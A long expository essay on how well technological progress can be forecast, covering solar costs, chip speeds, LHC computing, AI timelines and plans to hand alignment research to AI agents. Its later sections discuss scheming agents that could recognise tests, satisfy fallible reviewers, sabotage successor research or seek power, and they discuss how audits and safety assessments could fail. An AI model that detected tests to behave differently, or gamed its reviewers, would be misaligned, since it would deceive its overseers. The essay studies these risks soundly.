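Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treated cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The next change starts from wherever the cost has ended up, so a bad year is not made up later. A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift from them and extends it τ years ahead. The typical error in the logarithm of the cost is then about

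K·√(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the usual size of one year's shock. The first term under the root comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The second comes from misjudging the drift, and it becomes the larger one when the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back.

Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Their price had been falling by about 10% a year, with K at 0.15, and the data covered 33 yearly changes.

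| Years ahead | Middle forecast | Typical error, from the formula | Typical error if shocks carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | $0.50 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | $0.30 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 20 | $0.11 | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |

An error of 2.1 times means the price could easily be a factor of 2.1 above or below the middle forecast. The last column takes into account that unusually fast or slow progress in one year partly continues into the next. Farmer and Lafond needed this adjustment because, in more than 6,000 test forecasts, the squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts. For 2024, the adjusted method gives a middle forecast of 27 cents and a 95% range from about 6 cents to $1.30. Panels sold for roughly 10 to 12 cents that year, well below the middle forecast but inside the range.

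Planners usually want to know when a technology will reach a given price, and dividing the error in the logarithm of the price by the drift gives the error in that date. For solar panels, a forecast ten years ahead could easily be seven years out. For computer memory it could be four years out, and for transistors a little over two. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly also have larger shocks, roughly in proportion, so faster progress reduces the error in the date less than one might expect. On their average relationship, with about 30 years of data, a ten-year forecast would typically miss the date by four or five years.

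These figures apply only to technologies that are already improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their method therefore cannot predict whether a tool with no track record will start to improve. Experts do not necessarily do better. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

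### When single processors stopped getting faster

Even a long, regular trend can break. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), single-processor speed grew about 100-fold per decade until around 2004, but only about twofold per decade afterwards.

Heat limited how fast chips could run. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. To double the clock speed without using more power, engineers had to cut the voltage by 29%, and for decades they could do so because smaller transistors work at lower voltages. By 2004 they could not lower the voltage much further, and that October Intel gave up its plan for a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. Transistors kept shrinking, so manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip.

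Scientists had come to expect faster computers if they waited. Ian Fisk recalls in the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* that computing centres often retired their machines after three years, because new ones would be at least four times as fast for the same power. Manufacturers now often sell machines with five years of support.

The break would have ruined the plan to wait 35 months before starting a 100-month job, if the job had to run on one processor. With speeds doubling every ten years instead of every 18 months, the job would end at month 117 instead of month 61, later than if the group had started immediately. The critical timescale rises from 26 months to 173, so waiting no longer saves time on any single-processor job that takes less than 14 years.

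Groups whose calculations could run on many cores at once were better off, but someone had to rewrite their programs. In 2011 the National Research Council knew of no good general method for doing this, and warned that long-established programs were extremely hard to convert. It expected single processors to be 100 times slower by 2020 than the old trend implied.

At least one forecaster allowed for a slowdown. In his 1999 forecast for the squaring puzzle, Rivest predicted the slower growth rate almost exactly, but expected the slowdown to begin eight years later than it did.

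### The computing shortfall at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes protons together so that physicists can study the particles that come out. CMS and ATLAS are its two largest experiments. An upgrade due to start around 2030 will greatly increase the number of collisions they record and make each one harder to analyse. Elmer (2013) wrote in *The Need for an R&D and Upgrade Program for CMS Software* that, in the past, the same CMS software ran faster on each new generation of processors. Elmer warned that the fall in computing costs that CMS relied on would end without a programme to adapt the software.

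Early estimates in *New Technologies for Discovery* (2019) suggested that the upgraded experiments would need about 20 times as much computing as they then had. *HEP computing collaborations for the challenges of the next decade* (2022) records that funding agencies had already ruled out larger budgets. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, a fixed budget would cover a 20-fold increase in less than nine years. At the 15% annual improvement that physicists expected in 2019, it would take about 21 years.

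The gap has since narrowed, partly because later studies gave lower estimates and partly because physicists changed their software. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) calls the past decade's work on software and storage critical in reducing the need. *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* (2026) reports that ATLAS now expects to need 2.5 to 5 times as much computing in the first run after the upgrade and twice as much again by the end of the next.

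Planners usually assume that computing capacity will grow by 10 to 20% a year. At 10%, capacity takes almost ten years to grow 2.5-fold and 17 years to grow fivefold. At 20%, it takes five and nine years. The *JENA Computing Initiative WP2 Report* (2025) therefore warns that ATLAS may outgrow its computers even with ambitious software work. CMS was more hopeful, and *The U.S. CMS HL-LHC R&D Strategic Plan* (2023) describes scenarios that would keep its computing costs close to those of the current programme.

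Delays to the collider have helped a little. An 18-month postponement gives the experiments 23% more computing for the same money, assuming 15% annual improvement. But the recent surge in memory prices, which also affected the Rubin Observatory, reduces that gain. The 20-fold estimate was probably most useful as a warning, because it gave physicists a reason to start rewriting their programs a decade before the data arrived.

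### Forecasting how good a tool must be

Two scientists estimated how good a tool would have to be, but not when it would arrive. The physicist Kenneth Wilson had invented a way to calculate the effects of the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. His method replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. In 1989 Wilson warned that it might need a 100-million-fold increase in computing power and spectacular advances in algorithms before physicists could usefully compare its results with experiments.

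At one doubling every 18 months, computers would have needed 40 years to achieve the improvement that Wilson had mentioned. But in 2008 Stephan Dürr, Zoltan Fodor and colleagues calculated the masses of the proton and other light particles to within a few percent of the measured values. Their supercomputer in Jülich was only about 100,000 times as fast as the leading machines of 1989, roughly a thousandth of Wilson's improvement. Better algorithms made up much of the difference. In 2001, physicists had feared that calculations with quarks as light as the real ones would take too much computing power, but new methods largely removed that obstacle within about five years. Another group had matched several measured quantities in 2003, using an approximation that needed less computing power but was more disputed, so the date depends on what counts as a useful comparison. A programme that waited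 for Wilson's full hardware requirement would have waited until the late 2010s.

The electrons that form an image of a protein in an electron microscope also destroy the protein, so each picture has to be faint, and researchers average pictures of many copies. In 1995 the biologist Richard Henderson calculated that about 10,000 good pictures should be enough to show a protein's atomic structure, if its molecular weight was above roughly 100,000. A computer could not line up the pictures of anything much smaller. The best real images fell well short of the quality his calculation assumed.

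Better cameras closed most of the gap. From about 2012, microscopes could detect electrons directly and record short films, which let software correct the blur caused by the specimen's movement. In 2013 researchers at Henderson's laboratory in Cambridge used 30,000 pictures to determine the structure of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, in nearly atomic detail. In 2016 Alan Merk and colleagues determined the structure of an enzyme below the size limit, with a molecular weight of 93,000, and a year later another group did the same for haemoglobin, which is much smaller.

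Henderson's calculation gave biologists a physical reason to expect progress, because it showed that the method was sound but the images were poor. They could not have predicted from it that they would wait 18 years. Wilson's estimate was less firm, since nobody can calculate in advance how much a new algorithm will save. Both were more useful than a date alone, because researchers could use them to measure how much improvement was still needed.

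### Right about the technology, wrong about the date

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Timing Technology* that forecasters often correctly predict what will be possible and desirable, but that this is nearly useless because they cannot predict when. His main example is a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab. The lab's researchers described much of the networked life of the 1990s and 2000s, but hardly any of them became rich from it. Pets.com failed, although Americans later bought pet food online. Video calls flopped after they were shown at the 1964 World's Fair and became common on smartphones about half a century later.

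The reason, on this account, is that a technology depends on clearing many bottlenecks and nobody knows which will clear last. Sometimes the parts are ready before anyone notices. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, thought someone could have built its headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars. A company that waits for certainty usually finds that a competitor has already succeeded. Branwen recommends spreading money over many projects and returning to failed ideas when conditions have changed.

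The date errors calculated from Farmer and Lafond's results support the point about timing. The claim that forecasters usually get the technology right has weaker support, because Branwen's examples are mostly visionaries whose ideas worked. Kahn and Wiener's list also includes ideas that failed, and fewer than half of its entries came true on time. Research programmes can also tolerate larger timing errors than start-ups can. A company that launches five years early may go bankrupt, but biologists who drew gene maps five years before cheap sequencing could still use them to look for disease genes.

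### Forecasts of advanced AI

For AI, forecasters disagree about both the date and what will arrive. In the survey that Ord cited in 2014, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 among all 174 experts, but 2050 among a group of leading researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues later asked about a stricter milestone, machines that outperform people at every task. The median forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

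The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has publicly revised its dates several times. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, the single year they considered most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

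The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering at an AI company had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The group defines this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

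Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%.

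Lifland and colleagues extended recent trends in several simple ways and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they restricted their own model to futures that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Several of the methods use data about Anthropic and could share an error, so the agreement among the results deserves less weight. They also could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

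*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his mind and now expects superintelligence by 2030, and adds that there are many sceptics. An earlier post from Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. This does not directly contradict the November forecast, because the milestones differ and most of 2027 falls after the period the 6% covers.

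If AI does reach roughly human level in 2027, the 2014 median forecast, made 26 years ahead, will have been 13 years too late. That would be a large error but not an extraordinary one, since even a ten-year forecast for solar panels, which have a record of steady progress, could easily be off by seven years.

### When a tool comes early

The $1,000 genome arrived about 11 years sooner than the trend up to 2007 implied, and geneticists did more with it. But a programme that uses the waiting time to prepare may not be ready if its tool arrives early. Suppose it expects the tool in ten years, with a typical error of four years in either direction, and needs eight years to prepare. If errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 31% chance that the tool arrives before the programme is ready. Cutting the preparation to five years reduces the chance to 11%.

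A funder that expects AGI too late can also spend too slowly. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder should spend 5% of its capital a year if AGI is likely around 2050, but 35% if it is likely around 2030. Ignoring investment returns, a funder that followed the slower schedule from 2022 would have spent less than a quarter of its capital by 2027, compared with almost nine-tenths on the faster schedule. The slower funder could still hand out the rest quickly, but extra money cannot replace the years needed for research that must be done in sequence.

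A tool's early arrival does more harm if the tool is dangerous before the preparation is finished. The early proof of Fermat's Last Theorem endangered nobody, but an AI system that can replace researchers could speed up the development of its successors even if nobody has learned to align it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system by 2027. They call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. These measures would in effect postpone the tool until the preparation is finished.

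## Plans to leave alignment research to AI systems

In every main version of the plan to hand alignment research over to AI systems, people solve part of the alignment problem and the AI systems solve the rest. The human part varies in size between versions and is mostly larger in later ones. The preparation needed before the handover depends on what people expect the AI systems to do.

### A minimal viable product for alignment

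A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that people can use. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI. He wanted to build a system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. A complete solution might be too hard for people to find, but they would need to build only the first system, which could help align the next. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once.

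In this version, people would need to recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from other AI systems, but they would not need fundamentally new ideas of their own. Leike thought this was realistic because judging an idea is often easier than having it. If people could not judge proposals from AI systems, they would also struggle to convince one another that a human proposal was worth adopting.

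Leike thought the main drawback was that AI systems able to do alignment research might speed up AI in general more than they speed up alignment. Most experimental work on alignment resembles other AI research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other.

In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before Leike, agreed that such systems were extremely important but thought people should keep doing alignment research themselves. AI systems might become dangerous before they were good at alignment, or stay bad at parts of it. People who had done the research would know better what to train a system to do and how to recognise progress. If alignment was impossible, they might also discover this early enough to avoid building dangerous AI. Christiano thought getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing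 it directly.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. That deadline would have fallen in July 2027. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and using it to solve the rest of the problem.

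The team had three jobs to do before it could trust such a researcher:

- Find a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge, partly by having other AI systems help with the judging. Researchers call this scalable oversight.
- Check the trained system by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
- Test the checks themselves by training some models to be misaligned on purpose and seeing whether the checks detect them.

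The last job resembles calibrating an instrument on a sample whose contents are already known.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jeremy Kahn (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the share, which could have meant 20% each year or 5% each year. The team's leaders routinely failed to get the extra chips they requested. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

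The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but according to one of Kahn's sources it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. Its end is therefore little evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher is possible. The weakness in OpenAI's funding of the preparation was that the team had to ask every quarter for chips that the company also wanted for its products. Congress, by contrast, gave genome research its own budget lines.

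### What people would have to do first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith kept Leike's name for the goal but raised the standard to AI systems that safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building these systems may well be much easier than building an aligned superintelligence, and can't be harder, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build them.

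People would still need reliable ways to judge the research. They would also have to collect examples of good work, which are scarce in a young field, and adapt the AI systems to the job with suitable tools and training. Then they would need enough computing power, staff and time to use the systems properly. Carlsmith regards these practical shortages as extremely serious and has no answer to them beyond doing the work and making the time.

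Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that people should start automating this work at once. Hobbhahn considers it a bad plan to build a highly capable AI system and then ask it to "solve alignment", because nobody would know whether to trust the system, what to ask for, or whether its answer was any good. Hobbhahn would rather automate procedures that people have already worked out, such as writing tests for bad behaviour, so that each new model can improve them as soon as it is released. Researchers could also write down many well-defined projects for later systems to carry out, along with measures of success that are hard to cheat.

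Hobbhahn expects that AI systems as good as top researchers will make almost all of this work obsolete. It would still be worthwhile if it gave safety research a head start of a few months, because each model could then immediately help make the next one safer. Some preparation also takes a long time however good the AI is. Companies may need years to secure their buildings and hardware or to change how their staff behave. Someone must also persuade managers to allocate computing power to safety when other teams also want it. The Superalignment team failed to do this.

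Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) considers the most complete handover, in which AI systems would develop and align their successors, deal with dangers from other AI projects, and make nearly all the strategic decisions. People would first have to make sure that the systems were not scheming and that nothing else made their behaviour in tests misleading. People would then build tests of judgement and honesty on work that is hard to check, and improve the systems until they did well without merely learning the tests. They would also have to develop the systems' skills in areas that AI companies may neglect, such as careful thinking about confusing concepts.

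The first systems would not need to be perfect. Redwood Research hopes that good enough systems would make their successors better aligned and wiser, so that small faults would shrink from one generation to the next. It is fairly confident that something like this can happen but does not specify how good the first systems must be. If the handover starts well, it estimates that the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over other dangers. That figure is a guess, and the good start it assumes is the hardest part. Redwood also warns that a hurried handover carries huge risks and that more time would be much better.

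### What AI companies plan in 2026

OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment, by March 2028, eight months after the old Superalignment deadline. Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit careers organisation, he said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind meanwhile all seem to be trying to give their models a good character, using models to help supervise the training of other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. Anthropic mostly explains good values to its models, while OpenAI uses more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. Irving thinks this mixture could work but knows of no strong argument that it will.

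Researchers with ties to the companies have doubts too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview with Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking privately, Christiano expects better ways of grading AI work to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In 2022 Leike had expected to keep such systems useful with methods that largely existed already.

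### A chain of agents

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving and wrote their paper at the AI Security Institute, turn these plans into a simple model. It treats AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last:

1. People establish that the first one, Agent 0, is not scheming.
2. People and many copies of Agent 0 study how to align its successor, Agent 1.
3. They combine the results into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
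4. If the assessment is good enough, the developer puts Agent 1 into use, and copies of it join the research on Agent 2.
5. The same steps repeat with Agents 2, 3 and so on, until the series reaches superintelligence.

Under these plans, people hand the work over to AI agents gradually. Early on, agents run experiments while people choose the questions and write the safety assessment. Later, the agents invent new methods and measures and increasingly write the assessments themselves. People then act like a funding body, which reads the results of a grant and decides what to fund next.

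Proponents hope that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that Agent N can always understand Agent N+1 well enough to help align it. But if Agent N+1 will also do research, people need to know both that it is safe and that they can judge its work well enough to assess Agent N+2.

Mistakes can accumulate along such a chain. If each assessment had a 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous agent, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval over ten generations would be about 18%.

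### How the chain could fail without scheming

If Agent 0 is scheming, it could sabotage the research on its successors. People and agents might also never find a way to align the next agent, but then they would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and consider honest agents whose research appears to succeed. They argue that even then, everyone could become convinced that a dangerous system is safe.

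Researchers cannot safely test what a powerful AI system does when it could cause serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as the system's answers to questions about honesty, patterns inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models. It is hard to check judgements about what this evidence implies, so people training AI agents to make those judgements may reward wrong answers, which the agents will then learn to give.

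Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. In a similar example Irving gives from the board game Go, a program trained only against a weak opponent learns to beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. An agent trained to satisfy fallible reviewers could likewise become good at satisfying them and worse at research.

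Some errors would also be unlike any that people make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer could easily spot that, but models can pick up much subtler clues that no reviewer would think to look for. Agents also produce far more work than people do, so reviewers would have less time for each result. Eventually the research might depend on arguments that nobody can follow.

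Errors could spread further once agents design their own measures of alignment. If a measure has a hidden flaw, every later project that tries to improve the score inherits it. People might discover the mistake only after the developer has deployed a dangerous system.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Research papers can each be correct and still lead to a false conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave.

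Suppose an assessor starts out thinking an agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers each report a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so an assessor who sees ten passes can put the risk of scheming at about 0.1%.

Now suppose that the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a scheming agent would pass every test if it were. The chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is then

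0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101,

and the risk after ten passes is 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9%. An assessor who treated the papers as independent would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 90. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%, whereas a single equally good test that did not depend on the theory would bring it below 5%.

Climate scientists faced this problem when they combined estimates of climate sensitivity, but they could draw on evidence as different as ice-age temperatures and modern clouds. Copies of one AI agent share their training and weights, and their human reviewers tend to share blind spots. An assessor could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, which would make the connections between them easier to see, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice.

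### Judging the work and how it came about

If people could reliably judge alignment research, most of these problems would become manageable. Leike's readers argued in 2022 about whether they can. One reasoned that far more proposals look good to a reviewer than are good, so a system trained to please reviewers would mostly produce misleading ones. Another replied that the same reasoning would count equally against human researchers, who also have to convince reviewers. The first answered that people can observe their own thinking, and can trust a result partly because they know how they reached it.

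Carlsmith builds on the same distinction. A reader can judge a textbook on string theory by checking its equations, or by finding out who wrote it and how carefully they worked. Most judgements combine the two. Scientists usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but less reason to believe this of an AI system. Carlsmith therefore wants to study the AI systems as well as the research they produce, for example by learning how their behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another.

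Carlsmith would also automate the easier parts first. Much alignment research consists of experiments, and people have a fairly good record of judging experimental science. Agents could do huge amounts of this work, including experiments on how to judge AI research. People would then be better equipped to automate the conceptual work, which they can often judge only by whether an argument convinces them.

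The part of alignment research that is easier to automate may be smaller than it looks. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects agents to design and run experiments well, but counts designing measures and benchmarks, often the hardest part of an experimental project, as conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues add that even a routine search for a model's faults involves many decisions about what to look for and how to interpret the results.

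AI systems could help people judge the rest, but this has limits too. In one proposal, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Irving describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people played all the roles and argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater suspected a flaw but could not point to it, so the judge had no reason to believe there was one. The experimenters had fixed several earlier problems with the debates but could not fix this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution.

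### Training agents to find the truth

Critics say that AI systems trained to do research that people cannot do themselves will repeat human mistakes in more persuasive language. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, replies that people can train such systems without knowing the right answers, as long as they can recognise good ways of looking for answers, such as changing one's mind when the evidence changes.

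Joshua Clymer suggests training agents on questions that the human graders have no strong opinions about, such as how a change in student loans would affect university enrolment. Several agents with slightly different training could then debate an important decision, such as whether to release a model. To check whether the training had worked, developers could exclude everything published after 2020 from the training data and see whether the agents rediscovered the main findings.

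Clymer accepts that this fails if an agent's real aim is to win approval or gain power, because it would then appear to seek the truth only while that served its aim. So people would first have to rule out serious misalignment, and the agents would have to stay aligned while their work became much harder to check. Clymer expects groups of agents to notice and correct one another's lapses, as human institutions often do.

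One reader doubted that agents with vague or unstable goals would keep one another on task, and thought that most groups of people given the same job would eventually end up doing something else. Shared errors are also a problem, because agents with slightly different training still have most of their training in common. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unrelated experts.

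### Many imperfect safeguards

Sam Bowman of Anthropic would rely on many safeguards, each unreliable on its own. Developers would audit a model several times during training, using different methods at once. If an audit found a warning sign, they would look quickly for the cause, return to an earlier version and try again. They would continue until the model seemed well aligned. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change their plans and explain as best they could why the problem seemed so hard.

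This approach doesn't need any single method to work perfectly, but how well it works depends on how often training produces a safe model. Suppose the audits approve every safe model and catch nine out of ten scheming ones. If half of all attempts produce a safe model, about one in 11 of the models that pass is scheming. If only one attempt in 20 does, almost two-thirds of those that pass are scheming. A developer that has failed many times should therefore trust the next success less, which is a good reason to take Bowman's last step seriously. The audits also need to fail for different reasons, or they are no better than the ten papers.

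### Whether people could do it alone

Carlsmith's main argument for automation is that people are slow and scarce. If AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI while people do all the safety research, the people will probably run out of time. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 AI copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers each work ten times as fast as a person. In three months they would do 25,000 years' worth of research, which would take a field of 1,000 people 25 years.

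This is less impressive for work that must be done in sequence. Each copy would do only two and a half years of consecutive thinking in those three months, so a problem that needs 25 years of consecutive work would still take two and a half years. The argument is also about research that people can trust, and if people have to check the work, their own speed may again set the limit. Carlsmith suggests that they could let the research continue and step in only when they noticed a problem, but that does not help with errors they fail to notice.

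Even so, human research is a complete alternative to automation only if people also have more time. Bowkis and colleagues do not reject automation, but they want researchers to find out where it fails, for instance by asking agents to hide errors in a collection of papers and checking which errors reviewers catch.

### Postponing superintelligence

When 80,000 Hours asked when AI development should slow down, Irving answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. Irving expects superintelligence within two to three years and thinks it would be better to delay building it than to trust current methods. Training methods that keep a system aligned might need two to ten times as much computing power, which a company in a close race would find hard to accept. Even a pause of a few months could make such methods practical. Irving accepts that people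 would lose some benefits of better AI, but thinks they could spend ten years learning to make full use of the models that already exist.

Irving thinks it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but that a general slowdown might need agreement from fewer than ten people. According to Patel, Christiano wants AI companies to pause improvements to their training methods until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, another country could steal a system during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw things going wrong.

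Irving is also betting on automation in case no long pause happens. Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded in June 2026, plans to raise at least $100 million for alignment research and spend heavily on AI agents. Its founders think automated alignment research is possible, but not necessarily in time. They emphasize mathematical theory because a computer can check a proof, and a theory gives researchers a second way to spot false progress in experiments. Theory also suits what agents already do well. But a proof about a simplified model of AI does not establish that the real system behaves like the model, and someone has to choose the right definitions before anything can be proved.

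### How an AI researcher differs from a telescope or a sequencer

Unlike a telescope, an AI system good enough to automate alignment research could do harm if it arrives before researchers are ready for it, because it could probably also speed up the development of systems that nobody can align. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control would also be capable of expert alignment research, so at least one developer would probably have the tool before the danger became acute. Redwood Research thinks this is likely but not certain, so it recommends handing the research over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

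An AI system may also have aims of its own, and it may recognise a test and behave differently in it. That would make it harder to check than a sequencing machine, which makes the same kinds of error whether or not anyone is testing it. A laboratory can run a known sample through the machine to learn how far to trust the next result. Irving does not claim to know what a misaligned system would want, but points out that power and resources are useful for almost any long-term plan, and that companies are training their models to plan well.

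The makers of the tool also have different interests from its users. Companies could sell sequencing machines only if the machines read DNA accurately, which the genome project also needed. AI companies can earn a great deal from agents that write software, even if those agents are no good at alignment research. The companies also decide how much of their computing power goes to safety research, as the Superalignment team discovered.

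Customers in many industries want AI systems they can trust with work they cannot easily check, so companies have commercial reasons to solve part of the problem. Redwood Research expects this to at least partly deal with some of the hardest difficulties. Carlsmith is more cautious because mistakes in other industries may matter less and the solutions could come too late.

The comparison with instruments holds best where success is measurable. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly because people are more likely to notice errors in such work. For a planner, agents that reduce those faults resemble sequencing machines. People can measure the agents' performance and prepare for them by writing better tests, and a year's delay does no serious harm, provided that other AI research does not get far ahead in the meantime.

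The older cases also offer useful examples of how to prepare. Hobbhahn's ready-made procedures resemble the software that Rubin's programmers tested on another telescope's images before their own camera existed. Clymer wants to try agents on research whose results are already known, as do Bowkis and colleagues. The first computer forecasts were similarly for days that had already passed.

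## Tests and records of AI systems doing research

In 2022, Jan Leike proposed building an AI system just good enough to help align the next one. He later co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, released by April 2026), which tested how close today's agents come to that goal by giving them an open problem in alignment and comparing their results with people's.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

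People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves will sometimes give it wrong feedback. Researchers can study this with two models, a weak one that plays the part of the person and a stronger one that learns from it. In Wen and colleagues' main task, the models had to pick which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The student was about eight times as large as its teacher, which made many mistakes. The researchers scored each training method by

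(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

where the best accuracy is what the student achieves if it learns from the correct answers instead. A score of 0 means that the student ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including computing. The gap is very large, but the agents were free to invent new methods rather than tune published ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their success probably came from adjusting to that particular test.

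The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best one also helped a student learn to judge mathematical answers and computer code. A second worked for mathematics but failed for code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. The researchers also tried a method that had scored 0.78 on the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's regular training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set it up badly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents found them on.

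Wen and colleagues conclude that agents can already do research whose outcome a computer can score. They expect that designing good tests will become the main limit on such research.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten faults that an ordinary user might encounter. These are deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), prompt injection (where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, exploiting loopholes in a goal, and hiding uncertainty.

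For each fault, four agents first surveyed published research. Five other agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model that had the fault. In each round, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and another copy of Claude checked the code against the paper and the rules. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program tested the result and posted the score where all five agents could see it. The rules prohibited copying answers from a more capable model.

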